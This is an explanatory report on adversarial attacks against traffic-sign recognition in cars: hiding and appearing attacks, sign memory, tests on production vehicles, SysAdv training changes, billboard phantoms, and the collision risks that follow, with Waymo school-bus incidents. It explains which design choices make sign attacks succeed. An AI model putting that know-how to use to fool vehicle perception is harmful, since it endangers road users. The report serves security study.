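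If both attacks have a 50% success rate at model level (x = 0.5) and there are five segments (m = 5), a hiding attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and an appearing attack with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The table gives other values for five segments.

| Success in each segment | Hiding succeeds overall | Appearing succeeds overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
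| 90% | 59% | 99.999% |
| 98% | 90% | almost 100% |

To hide a sign nine times out of ten, an attacker needs a pattern that works about 98% of the time in each segment, while an appearing attack needs only 37% to succeed as often overall. If the success rate in each segment is the same for both, hiding can never be easier than appearing, because hiding has to work in every segment and appearing has to work in only one.

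Real attacks work better at some distances than at others. Wang and colleagues give an example with two distance segments, in which an attack always fails in one and always succeeds in the other, so its average success rate is 50%. An appearing attack with this pattern always works, but a hiding attack never does, because the car always memorises the sign in the segment where the attack fails.

To apply this to measured attacks, they divide the approach into n distance bands with success rates f₁ to fₙ and calculate

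hiding = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(m/n)

appearing = 1 − ((1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₙ))^(m/n)

The exponent m/n is the number of segments in each band. A single band with a low success rate can make a hiding attack fail, whereas an appearing attack can succeed if one band has a high success rate, even when many others have low ones.

### The older attacks, recalculated

Wang and colleagues printed new stop signs for RP2, SIB and FTE and measured them outdoors in six 5 m distance bands. They used the formula to estimate how often each of these white-box attacks would succeed against a car that keeps detected signs in memory.

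| Hiding attack | Average over the bands | Worst band | Estimate with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign from the network almost perfectly beyond 20 m, but not at closer range. A car would therefore detect and memorise the sign late, which can make the car brake harder, but the study's measure counts this as a failed attack. Against six other networks, the three attacks had an average success rate of 39.1% when measured frame by frame and 12.6% when sign memory was included.

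SIB allows the most direct comparison between hiding and appearing attacks.

| SIB tested on | Hiding, average | Hiding, with memory | Appearing, average | Appearing, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network it was designed for | 87.1% | 45.1% | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| Six other networks | 38.9% | 12.4% | 31.7% | 64.2% |

By the usual measure, the hiding attack looks three times as effective as the appearing attack in the white-box test. When memory is taken into account, the appearing attack succeeds about twice as often as the hiding attack in that test, and about five times as often on the other networks.

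Memory also reduces the benefit of some attack designs. SIB's nested pattern, with one part for long range and another for short range, raised the average success of an RP2 appearing attack from 67.6% to 82.8%. With memory, it raised the estimated success only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern already worked well enough at some distance.

### How much do these numbers depend on the assumptions?

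The estimates with memory depend heavily on t, which carmakers do not publish. The experiment with parked cars showed only that one second was long enough. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged their results over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. At 30 mph, the formula with SIB's hiding rates gives a success rate of about 70% if t is a full second, but only 0.1% if one frame is enough. The reported 45.1% is therefore an average of success rates that could differ widely from car to car.

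Speed matters for the same reason. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign, a 30 m approach gives it about 13 chances at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each one-second segment would hide the sign for the whole approach about 24% of the time at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. The rooftop tests therefore made hiding attacks unusually difficult, and the same signs might work more often on a real road. Low speed would have made an appearing attack easier.

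The segments are also unlikely to be independent. A pattern that fools a network at 20 m will often fool it at 15 m too. If all five segments had the same outcome, hiding and appearing would both succeed 50% of the time in the example above, rather than 3% and 97%. The car tests suggest that outcomes are closely linked, since each combination gave the same result in all three of its runs. Real success rates probably lie between the two extremes, with a smaller gap between hiding and appearing than the formulas predict.

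Three runs are weak evidence about any single combination, because an attack with a true success rate of 63% would still fail all three about 5% of the time. The overall pattern is much stronger evidence, because the 28 unsuccessful combinations add up to 84 failures. If each of those attacks had worked one time in ten, the chance of 84 failures in a row would be about 1 in 7,000. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but runs with the same sign in the same light are not entirely independent. Wang and colleagues explain that 30 runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours per car, and the light would have changed too much in that time for a fair comparison.

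The tests recorded only what the dashboard showed. A blank display means that the function failed to inform the driver, but it doesn't establish whether C2 would have driven through a junction with its driver assistance switched on, or whether the car has any function that stops at signs.

Wang and colleagues also did not try appearing attacks on the cars. The 64.2% and 87.6% for SIB come from academic networks and the memory formula. This is easy to miss in the university's announcement (UC Irvine, 2025), which describes attacks on "self-driving vehicles" that hide signs from some and make false ones appear to others. It also quotes Wang as saying that memory makes it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign. Only the calculations support that remark, not the tests on the four cars.

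### False signs on production cars

The simplest way to test a false sign on a real car is to put up an ordinary fake one. *Tesla Model 3 Traffic Sign Recognition Tricked With Fake Signs* (Loveday, 2020) reported that the British YouTube channel Tech Tekk did this to a Tesla Model 3 in 2020. The fake signs changed the car's speed limit and created stopping points where there were none. The test was informal, and a driver could also have recognised the signs, but it shows that a false sign does not need an adversarial pattern if the attacker doesn't mind people noticing it. Around the same time, researchers misled production cars with tape on a 35 mph sign and with projected images.

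An adversarial pattern is useful to an attacker who wants people to see something harmless. Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, used an image generator to make pictures that a detector would take for stop signs. A Tesla Model 3 detected 73% of the printed pictures as stop signs. Such pictures look less harmless to people when they include the word "STOP". In a later survey with 121 participants, 68% saw a real stop sign in pictures with the word, compared with 26% for pictures without it.

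That survey comes from *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, the 2025 paper on patches that look like logos or street art. Its attack, DiffSign, also uses an image generator, but adds two losses. One raises the detector's score for the chosen sign, and the other keeps the picture close to a description of something harmless, such as a ghost. Only 21% of participants saw a real sign in the pictures, compared with 90% for genuine signs. But only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life.

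The researchers tested DiffSign on production cars from two leading brands. They placed posters in front of the car or to the side, one meant to be read as a 5 km/h limit and the other as a "children crossing" sign. They drove past ten times in each scenario while someone in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of the runs.

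This is the strongest evidence so far that an appearing attack can transfer to production cars. It fits the prediction that making a false sign appear is easier than hiding a real one, but does not show that memory is the reason. DiffSign is a newer attack than the three in the rooftop tests, and its speed limit poster had already fooled YOLO v5 in more than 96% of frames by day and night. The tests covered only two systems and two types of sign. They did not include a false stop sign, partly because one of the cars does not recognise stop signs. Some of the researchers also worked on the 2024 study, so an independent test would be valuable.

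A car also has to detect a false stop sign early enough to react. In simulation, DiffSign made a car stop in all ten runs, but SIB's appearing attack never did. The simulated car recognised SIB's pattern only at short range, too late to affect its decision. The memory formula counts a detection at any distance as a success. That makes sense for a speed limit, which takes effect when the car passes the sign, but it overstates how often a false stop sign would make a car brake.

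Even repeated false detections of a stop sign may not make a car stop. In another simulation, *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes a pedestrian carrying a printed pattern past SimLingo, an AI driving agent. The agent reported more stop signs than pedestrians but never stopped for a sign. It did the same when the pedestrian carried only the flower picture used to conceal the pattern, so the pattern was not the only cause of the false detections.

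### A car in the experiment is not always the target

Some experiments include a production car without testing its sign recognition. For *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), researchers painted signs with fluorescent ink, lit them with an ultraviolet lamp and drove a Tesla Model Y towards them on a closed road. They used the car only to carry a dashcam and sent the video to a computer that ran academic networks, so the results do not show how Tesla's own system would respond.

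In the same study, the attacks worked less often in brighter light. The hiding attack fooled YOLO v3 in 91.6% of frames at 200 lux, a dim level, and in 31.5% at 3,000 lux. The appearing attack fell much less, from 98.3% to 89.6%. Wang and colleagues tested their printed stickers in sunlight of 25,000 to 30,000 lux.

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that projects a pattern onto a sign with an infrared torch and a printed transparent film. The equipment costs less than $50. The attack had success rates of up to 100% in some conditions, including tests from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. It requires a camera without an infrared filter and repeated access to the network's output probabilities, which a dashboard does not display. The researchers warned companies including Mercedes, Tesla and the camera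 supplier Mobileye. Such a warning means that a weakness may affect a company's products, even if no one has demonstrated it on them.

None of the production cars in these tests was a driverless taxi. The results do not carry over easily to one such as Waymo's, which can also check signs against its map. Adding a false sign might fool such a car more easily than hiding a real one, since a sign missing from the map could be real but new.

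### Have attackers used altered signs on public roads?

There appears to be no well-documented case of someone using an adversarial sign to harm road users. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a driver may not notice that the dashboard failed to show a sign, and police who find a sticker on a sign may take it for ordinary vandalism. Investigators would need the car's recordings to connect the sticker with an error.

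People interfere with driverless cars on public roads, but with simpler methods. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) describes a man in Denver who traps Waymo taxis behind traffic cones, throws eggs at them and leaves. Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026) reports that he first stops a taxi by pulling in front of it with his own car. The cones then keep it there, because Waymo's cars treat cones as marking an area they must not enter.

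The taxis recognise the cones correctly but cannot tell that the man has no authority to put them there. He needs no surrogate network or printed pattern, and his method works well enough to use repeatedly. Waymo put the total cost of the incidents at about $2,000, and the district attorney's office did not believe a crime had been committed, because there was no damage. According to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, it was still unclear in early December 2026 whether police could charge him.

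Someone who only wants to stop a driverless car therefore has little reason to design an adversarial sign. Such a sign would be more useful to an attacker who wants to stay away from the scene, affect many cars or make the cause hard to discover. The Denver incidents provide little evidence of how likely such an attack is.

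## What happens when a car misses a sign?

A car that misses a stop sign crosses the stop line without braking, as if the sign weren't there. What happens next depends on who else is at the junction. A map that marks the sign, an attentive driver or the car's own detection of crossing traffic can still prevent harm.

### From a missed sign to a collision

The probability of a collision on one approach is a product of five factors:

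P(collision) = P(miss) · P(no map) · P(no driver) · P(traffic) · P(not avoided)

Each factor is the probability of that step, given that all the earlier steps have happened. The table uses invented numbers for a stop sign that an attacker has altered.

| Step | Assisted car | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| The camera misses the sign until it is too late to stop | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No map supplies the sign | 0.5 | 0.02 |
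| No driver brakes | 0.1 | 1 |
| **The car runs the stop sign** | **2.5%** | **1%** |
| Someone is crossing at that moment | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither side avoids the collision | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **The car collides** | **0.075%** | **0.01%** |

In this example, the assisted car runs the sign 33 times for each collision, and the driverless car 100 times.

The traffic factor varies most from place to place. If q vehicles an hour cross at random times and the car is in their path for τ seconds, the probability of a conflict is 1 − e^(−qτ/3600). When τ is two seconds, the probability is about 1% with 20 vehicles an hour, 10% with 200 and 43% with 1,000. An attacker who picks a busy junction can therefore make a collision several times more likely without improving the sticker.

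The other factors can also rise together. A hedge that hides a sign may also hide crossing traffic, and a temporary sign at roadworks is missing from the map and close to people on the road. A sticker affects every vulnerable car that passes. If 100 vulnerable assisted cars pass each day, a collision probability of 0.075% per pass means about one collision every 13 days.

### A sign detected too late

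The stopping relation also gives the speed at which a car crosses the line if it detects the sign too late to stop. For speed v, detection distance d, reaction time t and braking rate a:

v_line² = v² − 2a(d − v·t)

The table applies this to a car that travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 6 m/s².

| Sign first detected at | Speed at the stop line | Car stops beyond the line by | Kinetic energy left at the line |
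|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 0 | – | 0% |
| 20 m | 22 km/h | 3 m | 17% |
| 15 m | 36 km/h | 8 m | 44% |
| 10 m | 45 km/h | 13 m | 71% |
| Never | 54 km/h | Does not stop | 100% |

A car that stops 3 m past the line may still be clear of the crossing traffic, while one that stops 13 m past it is probably in the middle of the junction. A test that records only whether the car detected the sign would count both as successes. Detection at 10 m is closer to a miss, because the car keeps most of its kinetic energy.

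### Hidden stop signs in a complete driving system

In their 2023 study, Wang and colleagues measured how often hiding attacks make a car run a stop sign. They tested three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) in five combinations with four detectors, and later tried the same three attacks on production cars.

A simulator may not show a printed sticker as a real camera would see it. The researchers therefore put printed signs beside a real road, filmed them with a phone from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured the detection rate in nine distance bands. They then randomly dropped the simulated car's stop sign detections to match these rates. The car also had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. It made ten runs for each combination at 25, 30 and 35 mph, which are common speeds on roads with stop signs.

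The attacks hid the sign in an average of about 45% of frames, but the car never crossed the stop line in any of the 150 runs. Most combinations of attack and detector hid the sign in 41% to 71% of frames. SIB on Faster R-CNN hid it in only 5.2%, so its 30 runs are weak evidence of how missing a sign affects the car.

The attacks failed because they worked at the wrong distances. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 m to brake. With SIB's pattern on the sign, YOLO v3 missed it in 62% of frames at 20 to 25 m, but in only 9.6% at 15 to 20 m, the last stretch in which the car could still stop. Apollo's tracker drops a sign only after six misses in a row. At a miss rate of 9.6%, the chance of missing the sign in six given consecutive frames is less than one in a million if the frames are independent.

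The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. The braking distances in the study match the maximum rate of 6.0 m/s². In a separate test at 35 mph, the original FTE pattern made a car braking at only 3.4 m/s² run the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. At 6.0 m/s², the car never ran the sign. The older attacks therefore delayed detection long enough to keep a gently braking car from stopping in time, but not one braking at the maximum rate.

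### Two design flaws and the 70% increase

Wang and colleagues traced the attacks' failure to two flaws in their training. One was that the attacks' designers, using expectation over transformation, gave every sign size the same weight, although the sign is small in most frames of an approach. A sign 30 pixels wide appears about 11 times as often as one 100 pixels wide. Wang and colleagues therefore chose each size s with a probability proportional to 1/s².

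The designers had also trained their patterns on distances at which hiding the sign doesn't affect whether the car stops. Once the car is closer than its minimum braking distance, it can't stop in time even if it detects the sign. Beyond a certain distance, the detector can't find even an unaltered sign. Wang and colleagues trained only on the range in between.

A simulation with RP2 shows that training a pattern on a wide range of sign sizes can make it much less effective beyond 10 m. A pattern trained on signs 30 to 416 pixels wide hid the sign in 98.6% of frames at 4 to 5 m, where hiding it was of no use, but in only 0% to 6% at 5 to 20 m. A pattern trained on signs 30 to 100 pixels wide did much worse at 4 to 5 m but hid the sign in 68% of frames at 10 to 15 m and 81% at 15 to 20 m.

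The researchers called the combination of both changes SysAdv. The table shows how often the car ran the stop sign.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | With SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

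The improvement of "around 70%" in the paper's abstract is in percentage points, from 0% to an average of 72%. It can't be a relative increase, because all the original rates were zero. The paper also reports that the share of frames in which the attacks hid the sign rose by a relative 33% overall and 122% in the range that matters for braking, where the average rose from 31% to 69%.

Neither change achieved much alone. The violation rate averaged 20% with the new size distribution and 28% with the narrower range. FTE's one success on YOLO v5 at 25 mph also required an extra loss term that smooths the pattern.

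The attack was more effective at higher speeds because a faster car has to detect the sign from farther away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. At 25 mph, the car can still stop if it detects the sign from around 10 to 15 m away. At that distance, SysAdv's usual pattern for YOLO v5 hid the sign in only 4.3% of frames.

The average covers only speeds at which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign, which excludes three of the nine combinations of attack, detector and speed. The paper is inconsistent here, because elsewhere it reports no violations with unaltered signs at any of the three speeds. With ten runs per combination, the margins of error are also wide, and even ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 75%.

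The simulation may underestimate attacks in one respect. It dropped each frame independently, but a real detector that misses a sign in one frame will often miss it in the next, and long gaps make a tracker drop the sign. The simulation may also overestimate attacks, because the attacker had white-box access and the simulated car did not memorise signs, whereas most of the production cars in the 2024 tests did.

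SysAdv's violation rate counts cars that cross the stop line, whether or not they hit anything. Wang and colleagues counted collisions when they applied the same method to a printed T-shirt that hides a pedestrian from the detector, and the collision rate rose from 47% to 82%. A hidden pedestrian is already in the car's path, so a miss can lead directly to a collision, whereas a missed stop sign can cause one only if someone else is crossing.

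### Stop, yield, no entry and speed limits

How much a miss matters depends on what the car would have done differently had it read the sign.

| Missed sign | What the car does | Who is most at risk | What can still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Crosses without stopping | Crossing traffic and pedestrians | Map, driver, detection of crossing traffic |
| Yield | Crosses without giving way | Traffic with priority | The same, often with a better view |
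| No entry | Drives against traffic or into a closed area | Oncoming traffic, road workers | Map of permitted directions, driver, detection of obstacles |
| Lower speed limit | Keeps its old speed | Anyone in its path | Map, driver, harder braking |
| School zone | Keeps its old speed near children | Children | The same, with less time to react |

Missing a yield sign is dangerous only when there is other traffic with priority. On an empty road it may change nothing, because a car that reads the sign correctly doesn't have to stop either. Junctions with yield signs often have a better view than those with stop signs, so a car that misses the sign has more time to detect other traffic.

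**No entry.** A car that misses a no-entry sign is in danger for much longer than one that misses a stop sign. Suppose it drives 300 m the wrong way at 10 m/s on a road that carries 200 vehicles an hour, also at 10 m/s. It will meet about three of them on average, with a 96% chance of meeting at least one, compared with 10% for the two-second crossing above. Both drivers may have a clear view of each other, so most of these meetings need not end in a crash, but the car has to avoid several vehicles instead of perhaps one.

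Waymo's driverless taxis made a similar error when they drove past ramp closure signs into freeway work zones in 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* The software put avoiding other freeway hazards first, failed to recognise the work zone, or both, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, so it is unclear whether recognition was at fault. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars over closed freeway lanes, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

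**Lower speed limit.** Missing a lower speed limit makes every later emergency worse, rather than creating danger at one particular moment. Suppose a car misses a 30 km/h sign and continues at 50 km/h, and a child steps out 10 m ahead. With a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking at 6 m/s², the car would have stopped after about 8 m from 30 km/h, but from 50 km/h it hits the child at about 40 km/h.

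**School zone.** The physics is the same, but a child is more likely to step out. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked, and the child reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents. Neither agency attributes the collision to a missed sign, but it shows that a car can detect a child, brake from a low speed and still fail to stop in time, which is why a higher speed near a school would matter so much.

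### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

The best-documented case of driverless cars failing to obey a stop signal involved school buses and no attack. An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off, and other vehicles must stop and wait. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) includes signs mounted on buses among traffic control devices.

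On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving and that the car could not see the lights or the stop sign (NewsNation, *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*).

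Waymo gave a different explanation for the wider pattern when it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or began to stop for a bus and then moved off too early. Waymo had designed them not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, some cars wrongly identified themselves as blocking the bus and drove on to clear its way.

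This was a fault in prediction and planning. The cars had recognised the situation well enough to yield to the bus, so they could have scored perfectly on a test of sign recognition.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. It noted that the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working while the cars passed the buses, so the later safeguards in the chain above were still in place. But 12 passes without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with a collision rate as high as 22% per pass.

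Waymo installed the corrected software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 20 November, the Austin school district wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed 19 school buses since the start of the school year. In one case, a student was still in the road. According to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), five of these violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the update. These five do not prove that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing it during most of that time.

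Later incidents are harder to explain that way. The district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of these incidents, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

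The remote assistant made the immediate error in this incident. The car's query suggests that its software was uncertain about the signals, but it had responded safely by stopping. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the software fix was adequate. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, and the agency also wants to find out what caused them, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has kept the number of incidents confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

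Planning software caused the incidents behind the recall, a remote assistant's wrong answer caused the one on 12 January and, by Waymo's account, a blocked view caused the one in Atlanta. For most of the incidents after the fix, no cause is public. No published evidence so far shows that a Waymo car had a clear view of a stop arm and failed to recognise it.

### How do human drivers compare?

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses about 39.3 million times a year in the United States, according to a 2025 survey cited in School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. If one in a thousand of those passings injured a child, about 39,000 children would be injured each year, far more than anyone reports. So for human drivers too, only a tiny share of violations end in a collision.

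Whether Waymo's cars do better or worse than human drivers around school buses is disputed. Waymo said it believed the November update had made them better, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, gave a back-of-the-envelope estimate that their record was perhaps ten times worse.

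A fair comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered, and NHTSA asked Waymo for its figure in December 2025. It also requires equally good records. Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras. The Los Angeles school district, where Waymo also operates, told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents. The cars may have committed fewer violations there, or there may have been fewer cameras to record them.

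Crash records for ordinary stop signs are similarly incomplete. Police record the crashes but not the many times a driver runs a stop sign without crashing, so the records alone cannot give the probability of a collision after a violation. The records also include both drivers who never notice the sign and enter the junction at full speed, much like a car whose camera missed it, and drivers who stop, misjudge a gap in the traffic and pull out slowly. Including the slower crashes would probably make a missed sign look less severe than it is.

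## What happens when a car reacts to a sign that is not there?

A car that brakes for a false sign usually has a clear road ahead, so the main danger is being hit from behind. The driver behind sees no reason to stop and may be following closely. Whether the two cars collide depends on how hard the first one brakes, how fast both are travelling and how far apart they are. If the first car stops and stays in its lane, it also endangers traffic that was still far away when it began to brake.

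### Two cars on a motorway

Suppose two cars are travelling 30 m apart at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when the first one brakes for a false sign. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 s and can then brake at 7 m/s².

If the first car also brakes at 7 m/s², it stops after v²/(2a), or about 64 m. The second car would need 109 m to stop, 45 m before its driver brakes and 64 m while braking. It has only 94 m, the gap plus the first car's stopping distance. It hits the first car about 3.6 s after that car starts braking, while travelling 38 km/h faster.

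If the first car brakes at 2 m/s² instead, the second is only 3 m/s faster when its driver reacts, and still about 28 m behind. If the second car then brakes fully, it matches the first car's speed in 0.6 s, and the gap never falls below 27 m. The table shows results for other braking rates, including the safe rate (3.4 m/s²) and maximum rate (6.0 m/s²) that Wang and colleagues used in their stop sign simulations.

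| First car brakes at | Smallest gap | Difference in speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 27 m | – |
| 3.4 m/s² | 23 m | – |
| 5 m/s² | 10 m | – |
| 6 m/s² | 0 | 21 km/h |
| 7 m/s² | 0 | 38 km/h |

The cars collide if the one in front brakes to a stop at more than about 5.7 m/s². If the vehicle behind is a lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s², the limit falls to about 3.5 m/s².

Gentle braking also leaves time for a driver behind who isn't paying attention. If the car brakes at 2 m/s², that driver could take 4.6 s to react and still avoid a collision, but at 7 m/s² they would collide if they took more than one second.

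### Speed and headway

When both cars brake equally hard, the second copies the first car's change of speed 1.5 s late. Each metre per second that the first car loses therefore costs 1.5 m of gap:

lost gap = loss of speed × reaction time

At 30 m/s, the following car travels 45 m during its driver's 1.5-second reaction time, so a 30 m gap is too short. At 15 m/s it travels 22.5 m, and the same gap is enough. But drivers usually leave less room at lower speeds. If the gap at 15 m/s is only 15 m, the headway is one second, as it was on the motorway, and the cars collide with a difference in speed of about 37 km/h. If both cars brake equally hard to a stop, they avoid a collision only when the headway in seconds is at least as long as the reaction time, whatever the speed.

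By the same relation, the number on a false speed limit sign can determine whether the cars collide. If the first car brakes hard from 108 to 60 km/h, the second loses 20 m of its 30 m gap and does not hit it. If the first car brakes hard to 5 km/h, the second would need a gap of 43 m, so it hits the first car. If the first car slows gently, the cars do not collide in either case.

Whether the cars collide also depends on how long the false braking lasts. One second of braking at 7 m/s² shortens the gap to the car behind by 10.5 m. If the software detects the error and releases the brakes within about 2.9 s, the cars in this example do not touch. A system that rechecks the sign while braking can therefore still prevent a collision.

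### A car that stays in the lane

Once the first car has stopped, the danger shifts to traffic farther back. A driver who arrives at 30 m/s, with the same reaction time and brakes as before, needs 109 m to stop. In a lane that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, about 17 arrive each minute, and every one has to stop or change lanes. A driver who doesn't notice the stationary car hits it at 108 km/h. The difference in speed is nearly three times that in the hard-braking example, and the energy of the impact, which depends on the square of that difference, is about eight times as large.

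A false stop sign may stop a car only briefly, because the planner lets it continue after the required stop. The car stays stopped longer if its system keeps detecting something it must not pass, or if it stops for some other reason and waits for a driver who does not respond.

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show how dangerous a stationary car can be. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) recounts reporting by the news site Electrek, which matched both crashes to reports Tesla had filed with the US regulator. On 6 October, at about 9.25 pm, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry, killing the 43-year-old driver. On 31 October, just after 3 am, another 2020 Model 3 stopped on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona. A Ford F-350 pickup struck it from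 behind, and its driver also died.

Tesla confirmed in its reports that a driver assistance system was engaged in both cars and that they were at 0 mph. But Popa reports that Tesla redacted the account of each crash, the software version and the field that describes where the system was designed to operate. So the public cannot tell why the cars stopped. A false sign, a false obstacle or a driver who had stopped responding would each fit the published facts, and nothing links either crash to sign recognition.

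### Phantoms from projectors and billboards

An attacker can make a car brake by showing it an image for less than half a second. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) called such images phantoms because they look like objects to a camera but have no depth. They tested two commercial systems: the driver assistance in a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a device that warns the driver but does not control the car.

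In one test, the researchers projected the figure of a pedestrian onto the road, and the Tesla braked for it. In another, they inserted a stop sign into a video advertisement on a digital billboard beside the road. The Tesla, which was steering and controlling its own speed, stopped in the middle of the road. The sign had to be visible for only about 0.4 s for the Tesla to react reliably, and for about 0.125 s for the Mobileye device.

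These times are plausible for a system that confirms a sign over several frames. At 20 frames a second, 0.4 s gives eight frames, twice as many as Baidu's Apollo tracker needs to start a track.

The billboard attack has practical advantages over a poster. An attacker with access to the billboard's software can change the advertisement remotely, and nothing unusual remains at the roadside afterwards. A driver who is watching the road may never notice the sign. An investigator would have to find it in the car's recordings or in the advertisement file.

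The results come from 2020 hardware and software. Tesla has since replaced its driving computer and cameras and stopped fitting radar for driver assistance in most of its cars, so a current Tesla may be easier or harder to fool. The Model X had radar and still braked for the projected pedestrian, so radar was not a reliable safeguard even then.

Sign memory could make a brief phantom more effective, because a single detection can last until the car has passed the spot. Wang and colleagues never showed their cars a sign for less than one second, so it is unknown whether a 0.4 s flash would be enough.

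### DiffSign and the distance at which a car reacts

The DiffSign attack made false signs appear on the displays of two production cars using posters, which need no projector or access to a billboard. The attack exploits a difference in how people and detectors recognise signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports that in a test with 100 participants, only 19% recognised pictures as a stop sign when the word "STOP" was missing. The detector still identified a stop sign in 82% of cases. It depended more on shape and colour, and its detection rate fell to 62% without the usual shape and 69% without the usual colour.

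An image generator can produce a picture that lacks the features people use to recognize a sign but keeps those the detector uses. The generator starts with random noise, which the attack adjusts repeatedly until the resulting picture fits a written description and fools the detector.

At first, this method had a success rate of only 14.6% in simulation with Chinese speed limit signs, because the generator knew too little about them. The rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers started from a picture of a real 5 km/h sign and had the generator replace the number with something else, such as a robot.

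They printed the resulting images as posters 60 cm wide and filmed them outdoors with a camera set up like those in Apollo's cars, from several angles and at distances from 30 m down to zero. YOLO v5 reported the intended sign in 83.3% of frames across both signs and all conditions. It reported the false stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night, while the rate for the false speed limit hardly varied with the light.

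Results at long range varied by detector. The table shows how often detectors the attack was not designed for reported the false stop sign in sunshine and from straight ahead.

| Detector | 10–15 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 99% | 85% | 98% |
| YOLO v11 | 95% | 41% | 62% |
| YOLO v4 | 93% | 32% | 17% |

The simulated car stopped for DiffSign's poster in all ten runs and never for SIB's, mainly because DiffSign's poster could be detected from farther away. YOLO v3 detected DiffSign's poster from up to 30 m away but SIB's only from about 15 m, even though the SIB attack was built on YOLO v3.

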